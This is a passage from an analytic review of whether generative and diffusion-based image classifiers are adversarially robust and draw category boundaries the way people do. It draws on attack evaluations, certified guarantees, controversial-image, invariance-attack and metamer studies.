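The refined classifier is the most robust to the two attacks combined, although the L2-trained network is slightly more robust to the L2 attack. Both adversarially trained networks learned from extra pictures generated by a diffusion model, so the comparison isn't purely between generative and discriminative methods.

JEM is far easier to mislead here than the adversarially trained networks, yet in the experiment by Golan and colleagues it predicted people's ratings of controversial photographs about as well as such networks did. This counts against the view that robustness fully explains how well a model predicts people's ratings. The evidence is weak, however, because Golan and colleagues used different adversarially trained networks and a version of JEM whose 20 refinement steps probably made it harder to mislead.

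To save time, Chen and colleagues modified their classifier's diffusion network to predict the noise for all ten classes at once. When they trained this network directly on labels, keeping the same scoring rule, it reached 82.5% accuracy but had no robustness. The original classifier's robustness must therefore come from learning to remove noise rather than from the scoring formula. They suspect that a network has to find robust features to denoise a picture. This supports generative training, but a network that learns to denoise also trains only on noisy pictures, and such training can by itself make a discriminative network less sensitive to fine detail.

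Their theoretical argument is less persuasive. They derive the best possible diffusion classifier for a set of images and find that it keeps 100% accuracy under attack. But this ideal model is fitted to both the training and the test pictures, so in effect it stores every test picture with its correct label. Changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels moves a picture by an L2 distance of at most 1.7, so the nearest stored picture will normally still be the original. The ideal classifier closely resembles the controversial-image study's kernel density estimator, which mislabelled 61% of CIFAR-10 pictures it had not stored.

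The refined classifier's lead over adversarial training varies on larger tasks. With 100 classes, it kept 53.1% accuracy on 128 pictures, compared with 42.7% for the best adversarially trained network. On a simplified version of ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, the accuracies were 58.4% and 56.6%, a difference of four or five of the 256 pictures tested.

### Why a failed attack can mislead

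An attack can fail because no harmful perturbation of the permitted size exists or because the attacker didn't find one that does. Missing one is a serious risk with diffusion models because their gradients are slow to compute. Zimmermann and colleagues needed about 90 minutes for each pass, so they could test only a few pictures. Their 216 successes out of 216 are still convincing evidence for their conclusion, but if the attack had failed, the same small effort would have proved very little.

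A diffusion model also adds fresh noise each time it processes a picture, so a gradient computed with one draw of noise partly reflects that draw. The attacker's perturbation is then suited to noise that won't occur again. Averaging gradients over many draws helps, but multiplies the computation required.

Tests of a related defence show how large the error can be. Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary discriminative classifier. One such system had a reported accuracy of 71.3% under attack on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues brought it down to 44.5% with exact gradients and larger steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested purification with the same noise during the attack and the final test, and accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. A real attacker wouldn't know the noise in advance,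 so the lower figure understates security. But it is the better measure of whether a classifier sees as people do, because the robustness of human-like features should not depend on the attacker not knowing the noise.

Chen and colleagues checked whether randomness was hiding useful gradients from the attack. For the plain diffusion classifier, gradients from repeated draws pointed in almost the same direction, so randomness probably didn't hide much, and its 35.9% accuracy under attack is fairly trustworthy. The refined version is harder to judge, since refinement is itself a form of purification. An exact gradient through all five refinement steps needed too much memory, so they could compare exact and approximate gradients only for a single step. Accuracy was 69.5% under attack with the exact gradient and 69.9% with the approximate one, which suggests that the approximation is good, at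 least for one step.

Another result is also reason for caution. When Chen and colleagues placed the refinement before an ordinary network, accuracy under attack was 71.7% if each step used one randomly chosen noise level, but 2.3% if each step averaged over all the noise levels. They attribute the difference to a smoothing effect of randomness and say their attack allowed for randomness. When a diffusion classifier followed the refinement, accuracy was 80.1% with random noise levels and still 73.2% with averaging. So most of the full system's protection doesn't seem to depend on random refinement steps.

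Their test of an attack that slightly warps the picture is also suspicious. The attack cut the adversarially trained networks to between 3% and 5% accuracy, but the plain diffusion classifier scored 93.55% with and without it. Since that score didn't drop by even one picture in 512, the most likely explanation is that the attack wasn't working on the diffusion classifier.

### Guarantees that no attack can overturn

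A mathematical guarantee avoids these doubts. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change as the picture changes. The limit comes from averaging over added noise, and it would hold for any network with outputs between 0 and 1, even one that had learned nothing about images. The guarantee also covers only very small changes, with an average L2 distance of 0.156 for the plain classifier, and the method can never guarantee more than 0.39.

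To get stronger guarantees, Chen and colleagues had the classifier label many noisy copies of a picture and take a vote, a method called randomized smoothing. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and votes of 90% and 10%, for example, R is about 0.64. On CIFAR-10, the method labelled 70.7% of pictures correctly with a guarantee of at least 0.5, and 38.2% with a guarantee of at least 1.0. The figure at 0.5 was 6.1 points better than that of the best earlier method, which denoised each noisy copy and gave it to a discriminative classifier. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, 38.3% had a guarantee of at least 0.5.

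So at least some of the robustness on photographs is real. But these distances are tiny by human standards. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each pixel by about 2 brightness levels. The typical L2 change that misled ABS, spread evenly over a digit, changes each pixel by about 21. The guarantees rule out some invisible adversarial examples, but they don't show what a photograph looks like when a change is large enough to switch the label.

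### Where this work stands in 2026

Several groups have tried to make generative classifiers more robust. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) applied adversarial training to generative models, which then matched the best robust discriminative classifiers of the time. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports that a classifier based on Stable Diffusion was strongly robust on CIFAR-10, and that training it on the correct labels made it more so. Searches of arXiv turned up no later attack aimed specifically at diffusion classifiers, so their robustness has been tested less than that of purification.

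Adversarial training remains the standard method. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), all the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, depend on it. That work uses diffusion models only during training, to supply extra pictures and shape the classifier's internal features, so labelling a picture takes no more computation than usual. Chen and colleagues' plain diffusion classifier took almost 10 seconds to label each CIFAR-10 picture, while an adversarially trained network took a hundredth of a second.

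A faster kind of generative classifier raises a different doubt. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2026) used a model that turns a picture into a series of symbols, from coarse to fine, and predicts each stage from the earlier ones. On 100 ImageNet classes, it came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 1/89 of the computation, but it wasn't as robust to changes in the kind of picture. Noise too slight to alter a picture visibly could also change 69% of its symbols, and with them its likelihood. Averaging over several noisy versions reduced the problem, so here too, added noise made the likelihood more stable.

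### Backgrounds and shortcuts

In the invented example, an attacker changed the label by changing the lawn. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (July 2026) measured how much ordinary background changes affect a diffusion classifier. It compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that uses the same text encoder, on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes.

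| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Redrawn to suit the class | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Conflicting backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 percentage points and OpenCLIP's by 6 to 7. Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10 points and barely affected OpenCLIP's. The researchers attribute this to the scoring rule, which adds up the prediction error over the whole picture, so large regions count for more than small ones. They found a similar weakness with large objects. When the wrong caption misnamed a small object but named the largest one correctly, the diffusion classifier preferred the correct caption 59% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenCLIP.

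The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers showed that more of the error falls on the background than on the object, but error that is equal under every caption cancels out. The background can affect the label only when the caption changes how well the model predicts the background, and the drop in accuracy shows that this happens.

This seems to contradict Li, Kumar and Pathak's bird-picture test, in which the generative classifier handled misleading backgrounds better than the discriminative one. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues also report that their diffusion classifier lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture than its accuracy on familiar kinds would predict.

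The two findings are compatible, because the tests pose different problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of seabirds appear over water and 5% over land, and the reverse for land birds. For a good generative model, seeing a seabird over land favours the wrong label by log₂(0.95/0.05), or about 4 bits, however many pixels the land covers. The bird itself can easily outweigh that, but only if the model has learned how each class looks against both backgrounds. Stable Diffusion had probably seen few objects against the artificial colours and textures of the 2026 study, and nothing in its training limits how much its errors on such a background can differ between captions. Because the classifier models the whole picture, those differences can mislead it.

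An adversarial perturbation is closer to the second case, because the attacker searches for changes that the model handles badly. If those changes can be in the background, a diffusion classifier could switch from "cat" to "dog" while people still see a cat.

### What attacked photographs look like to people

Zimmermann and colleagues measured accuracy under attack, as did Chen and colleagues. Neither group reported what people see in the altered photographs or whether the photographs resemble the wrong class. The closest human evidence on photographs is still the JEM experiment with controversial images.

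The score-based classifier's adversarial examples almost certainly don't look like the wrong class to people, although it models photographs very well by the usual measure. The attack results are nearly enough to show this on their own. The classifier changed its answer on all 216 pictures after changes of at most 8 levels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that attacks of this size mislead people on some CIFAR-10 pictures, but it is hard to believe that they would do so on all of them.

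The results for diffusion classifiers are more compatible with the claim. With refinement, the classifier still labelled about three quarters of the pictures correctly at 8 levels. Misleading it on those pictures would take larger changes, which might be visible and might look like another class. Chen and colleagues had no reason to test larger changes, because a security benchmark stops at a fixed limit. Testing the claim would require raising the limit until the label changed on most pictures, then asking people to name what they see.

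## Whether people and models draw category boundaries in the same place

A perturbation that changes what people see usually makes an image very different from anything in a classifier's training set. Most robustness tests make only small changes to ordinary images, which alter neither a robust classifier's answer nor a person's. So a classifier and a person can agree on every ordinary image and every slightly changed one, and still draw category boundaries in different places.

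A person and a classifier can be equally robust yet draw the boundary between 4s and 9s in different places, as an invented example shows. Let s measure how open a digit's top is and r how sharp its corners are, with s = r = 1 for a typical 4 and s = r = −1 for a typical 9. Suppose the person answers "4" when 3s + r is positive, and the classifier does so when s + 3r is positive. Both label typical digits correctly. For a typical 4, both sums equal 4, and the smallest L2 change that flips either answer is 4/√10, or about 1.26.

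An attacker who follows the classifier's gradient will mostly round the corners. The classifier's answer flips at a distance of 1.26. If the attacker keeps going in the same direction, the person's answer flips too, at 2.11, just as perturbations from robust networks changed people's answers in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments. Yet the person sees a digit with a closed top and sharp corners (s = −1, r = 1) as a 9, while the classifier labels it a 4. This digit is at a distance of 2 from any typical digit, so adversarial training with changes of up to 1.26 would never reach it.

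If no training image combines a closed top with sharp corners, training on real digits doesn't determine how a classifier that learns only p(y|x) should label an image that does. A generative classifier has to assign that image some probability under each digit, but the probability depends on the assumptions built into the model. Experiments are needed to test whether these assumptions lead to the same answer a person would give.

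### Images that split robust classifiers

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues reported searching for images of this kind with four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four were adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4 brightness levels. In the earlier controversial-image experiments, images that made two robust networks disagree often showed nothing recognizable, so the researchers searched only among pictures that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, can produce.

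BigGAN draws a picture from 128 random numbers and a setting for the class. The search adjusted those numbers along with the balance between two target classes, for example lion and race car. It minimized

−log p_A(lion|x) − log p_B(race car|x)

which is low only when model A is confident of a lion and model B of a race car. An evolutionary procedure tried 22 candidates at a time and moved toward the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. It used only the models' outputs, so misleading gradients could not spoil it. With eight classes and six pairs of models, the researchers collected 1,008 images.

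Sixty people each judged 168 of the images without a time limit. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

| Who or what predicts a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on images made to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four models, on images made to split other pairs | 64.6% to 72.0% |
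| 17 other robust classifiers, average | 67.3% |
| Another participant, average | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine participants | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The bottom row covers the same images as the top row, so people saw much the same thing in these pictures. The models did no better on choices that people marked as certain. The four models matched 48.0% to 52.6% of these choices, while the majority choice of the other participants matched at least 92.6%. An analysis that also accounted for confidence found a weak match for the two convolutional networks (0.10 and 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and no significant match for the transformers.

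The two models behind an image always give opposite answers, so each human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average match rate over all four models has to be about 50% whatever people do. Individual models can still score higher or lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one of the four models, with as much variation as real people show, that model matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices. A model with human-like boundaries would therefore have stood out, but all four scored near 50%. This result can't show how far the models are from people, because two nearly human models would also score 50% if each matched people on half of the images where the two disagreed.

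The 17 other classifiers give a better idea of how far apart people's and models' boundaries are, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images. They agreed with a participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so adversarial training doesn't seem to lead networks to a common boundary. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people more often. These comparisons may exaggerate the gap somewhat, since the search kept pictures on which robust classifiers disagree, and the 17 are also robust classifiers.

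All the classifiers had training against L-infinity changes. L2-trained networks, whose perturbations moved people more in Gaziv and colleagues' tests, might do better here.

Reznik and colleagues suggest that a generative objective could help, because it also guides a classifier on images unlike those it was trained on. They add that nobody has tested whether generative classifiers have more human-like boundaries at the scale of ImageNet. One likely reason is the computation needed to run diffusion-based classifiers, which Li, Kumar and Pathak call impractically high. The study ran nearly 2,700 searches, and a single search can involve 11,000 candidate pictures. The 2023 diffusion classifier takes about one second per class, so scoring eight classes for every candidate in a search that size would take about a day.

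A generative classifier could score the finished images on their two target classes in about half an hour, but the result would be hard to interpret. The four robust models did much better on images aimed at other models than on images aimed at themselves, and a generative classifier would have the same advantage on all 1,008 images because none were aimed at it.

### When people change their answer and the classifier does not

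An invariance attack is the reverse of the usual adversarial attack. It changes an image until people give it a new label but the classifier keeps the old one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this attack on handwritten digit classifiers, including ABS, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

The researchers made the altered digits without using any classifier. To alter an 8, for example, a program rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits to find the one that differed from the 8 in the fewest pixels, which might be a 3. It then divided the differences into clusters and applied only those needed to make the 8 look like a 3. A second version moved every pixel toward its value in the other digit, by no more than a fixed amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

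Forty people then labelled the changed images. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Changing about 25 pixels succeeded for 55 of 100 digits. Changing each pixel by up to 0.3 (on a 0-to-1 scale) succeeded for 21, and by up to 0.4 for 37. Changes made by hand within the 0.4 limit succeeded 88% of the time.

The last three columns of the table show how often each classifier gave the new label when people changed their answer. The first column of numbers comes from an ordinary attack, in which the right answer is the original digit.

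| Digit classifier | Ordinary attack, up to 25 pixels | New label, few pixels changed | New label, changes up to 0.3 | New label, changes up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ABS with pixels rounded to black or white | 63% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 40% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

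In many cases, people saw a new digit in the changed image but ABS did not choose that digit. This is a problem for the idea that ABS answers "4" until an image stops looking like a 4. Both versions of ABS adopted people's new label less often than the undefended network did. However, the numbers of digits are small, especially for changes of up to 0.3, and a classifier that missed the new label may have chosen a third digit rather than kept the original label.

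A classifier with the same boundaries as people would do well on both tests. The undefended network doesn't meet this standard despite its lead, because the ordinary attack reduces its accuracy to zero. When only a few pixels change, ABS comes closer than the L2-trained network, doing slightly better on the ordinary attack (43% against 40%) and much better on the invariance attack (58% against 27%). ABS's advantage is modest evidence in favour of the generative classifier, but it disappears when every pixel may change a little.

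ABS's use of squared distance probably explains many of its misses. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that adding a 20-pixel stroke to a 3 makes people see a 5. The altered image might lie at a squared distance of 20 from the best 3 that ABS can generate and 26 from its best 5, because the rest of the digit still has the slant and thickness of the original 3. ABS would then classify the image as a 3. People treat the new stroke as decisive, but it makes up only 20 of the 784 pixels in ABS's score.

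Tramèr and colleagues argue that every simple measure of distance has this problem. In one of their examples, an L2 change of 19 can replace a small goldfinch with a pineapple in a photograph, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that keeps its answer under all changes of that size will miss the pineapple, but one that keeps it only under smaller changes may be misled by larger ones that people would ignore. A distance that always matched human judgment would avoid this choice, but the researchers prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

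One digit network came with a proof that it keeps the correct original label on at least 87% of test digits under any changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the hand-altered digits, they matched on 12%. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the changes leave the correct label the same, and people's labels often changed.

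Ordinary tests don't reveal excessive robustness because MNIST contains few digits that fall between two classes. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree more closely with people, but those trained against large changes still agreed with people less than the undefended network did.

### Images that a model treats as equivalent

An invariance attack makes a limited change to a real image. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, removed that limit. Two physically different stimuli are metamers if an observer's visual system responds to them identically, as when two mixtures of light look like the same colour. To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded its responses to a photograph at one stage of processing, then altered random noise until it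 produced nearly the same responses. Every later stage also responds nearly identically, so the network gives both images the same label.

People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of a network were easy to recognize because they closely resembled the original photograph. Those from the last stages of ten standard networks looked like noise, and people's accuracy on them was close to chance. The same was true for networks that learned without labels.

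Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognizable, but never as recognizable as photographs. Feather and colleagues explain why robustness isn't enough. A robust classifier gives the label "cat" to every image that people can't tell apart from a particular cat photograph, but it could also give that label to many images in which nobody sees a cat and still be robust.

Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, were equally robust. But the version designed to filter out fine detail before reducing the image's resolution had far more recognizable metamers than the version whose first stage was modelled on the visual cortex.

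Training networks to rely more on shape did not make their metamers more recognizable to people, so the strong shape bias of text-to-image classifiers is little guide to whether people would recognize their metamers. People recognized an ordinary network's metamers more often when the researchers kept them smooth, but still less often than those of an adversarially trained network. Removing fine detail therefore seems to account for only part of the difference between the two networks.

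Most of the mismatch between people and networks is specific to each network. When people couldn't recognize a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), other models usually recognized fewer than 20% of late-stage metamers, but did much better on metamers made to satisfy several convolutional networks at once. Metamers made this way can't depend on the quirks of a single network.

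People may have quirks of their own, but researchers can't compute gradients through a person's visual system to find them. *MAME* describes a method that instead uses people's feedback to search for human metamers. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, because adversarial training and design changes reduced them considerably in networks.

None of the visual models in their experiments was a generative classifier. A metamer would have to meet a stricter condition at the last stage of a JEM, because the logits also determine p(x) up to a constant factor. It would have to be as probable under the model as the original photograph. If the JEM's estimate of p(x) were accurate, static could not be a metamer of a photograph. But some generative models assign higher probability to blurred or blended pictures than to real ones, so matching the probability doesn't guarantee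 a recognizable picture. The closest existing result is from Schott and colleagues, who searched for images starting from noise and judged the resulting digits unrecognizable for discriminative networks but not for ABS.

### How many kinds of image count as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much a network accepts. For each class, they considered all the images to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network passed 90%. They then estimated how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio

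d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where λ_j is the variance of the samples in direction j. If two directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 2. If the two variances are 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

For CIFAR-10 pictures, d can't exceed 3,072. It was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower values, down to about 250 for the most robust. Almost all the samples looked like noise, but the researchers could make out some horses, dogs and deer in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks.

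They conclude that networks classify far more images as cats than people do, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. A set of images that extends in nearly every direction will lie close to any picture. In a simplified model that uses ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises to 3,072.

The numbers are less comparable than they look. The figure of 10 covers only photographs, although people also recognize cats in drawings and noisy pictures. The standard network also labels most photographs correctly, and a sample of those would give a value near 10. The figure of 3,060 reflects the search's starting point, uniform noise, which has a participation ratio of 3,072. A vulnerable network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its samples remain almost pure noise. A robust network requires a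 larger change, which lowers the ratio, so part of the relation between robustness and dimension comes from the method. The study still confirms that standard networks confidently label noise as objects, and that even the most robust networks often do so.

The networks in this comparison were discriminative, and training on p(y|x) alone doesn't limit how many images a classifier can accept. A generative classifier could set a limit by rejecting improbable images. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/c images can each have a probability of c or more. The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues needs about 9,550 bits for an average CIFAR-10 picture, which corresponds to a probability of 2⁻⁹⁵⁵⁰. If it rejected every less probable picture, it could accept at most 2⁹⁵⁵⁰ of the 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible ones. A practical limit would have to be somewhat looser to avoid rejecting many real photographs.

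However, the limit applies only if the classifier uses it to reject images, and it restricts how many images the classifier accepts but not which ones. Invisible changes fooled the same classifier on every image its creators attacked, so it can't have drawn its category boundaries where people do.

### From duck to rabbit

A more direct way to locate a boundary is to change a picture gradually from one category to another and record where each observer switches. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion for this in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*. Stable Diffusion turns a caption into a list of numbers before generating an image. They mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in proportions from 30% to 70% rabbit and generated 300 pictures.

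Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and answered "duck" or "rabbit". To their answers, the researchers fitted the curve

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(α − α₀)])

where α is the share of rabbit in the mixture, α₀ is the share at which both answers are equally likely, and β describes how abruptly the observer switches. (The full version also allows for occasional lapses.) They fitted the same curve to eight ImageNet classifiers, after simulating individual answers from each classifier's probabilities.

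The pictures also varied in how strictly the generator followed the caption. People switched at between 47% and 49% rabbit, depending on this setting. The classifiers switched earlier, at between 36% and 46%, and this was true of all eight at every setting. Most of them also switched more abruptly. The pattern was similar for elephants and rabbits, though the classifiers' shift was smaller and AlexNet's went the other way.

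Some of the difference may come from the labels. The researchers counted two ImageNet classes as ducks, the drake and the red-breasted merganser, and three as rabbits. A generic duck might fit neither duck class well, which would make "rabbit" more likely without any difference in how the classifier processes the picture. The midpoint of the mixture is also only a common reference point, not the correct boundary. So the study shows that people and these classifiers switch between "duck" and "rabbit" at different points, but it doesn't show why they differ.

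The researchers generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion but didn't test any diffusion model as a classifier. Stable Diffusion would be a poor choice because it would be labelling its own drawings, and it might switch labels near the midpoint for that reason alone. Another text-to-image model could label the same pictures without this problem.

### Boundaries that differ from person to person

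Comparing models with people also assumes that people share a boundary. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* tested this with digits that a diffusion model generated near the boundaries of several networks. In the final data, which cover 246 people and 19,943 images, people disagreed to some extent about more than half of the images. Before further training, however, a VGG network's uncertainty about an image was almost uncorrelated with people's disagreement about it (a correlation of 0.08).

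The researchers then trained the networks further on people's answers. The correlation for VGG rose to 0.74, and the networks' accuracy at predicting individual answers rose by about 20 percentage points. Training them again on one person's answers added about 5 points and helped for 241 of the 246 people, so some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between individuals, not just noise.

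In a second experiment, 18 people each labelled about 500 digits, and the researchers fitted a network to each person's labels. They then used pairs of these networks to generate new digits that one person should read as, say, a 3 and the other as a 5. The two people gave different target answers only about 3 percentage points more often than they did for the original images. When they did differ, the share of cases in which each person gave the intended answer rose by about 12 points. Individual boundaries could therefore be predicted, but only weakly with this much data.

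A fair test shouldn't require a generative classifier to match an average that no individual follows. The 81.3% agreement that Reznik and colleagues found between pairs of participants is a more suitable target. The VGG result shows that a discriminative network can learn much of where people disagree if it trains on their answers. Human-like boundaries can therefore be credited to generative modelling only if a generative classifier learns them from labelled images alone, and matches people more closely than a discriminative network trained on the same data.
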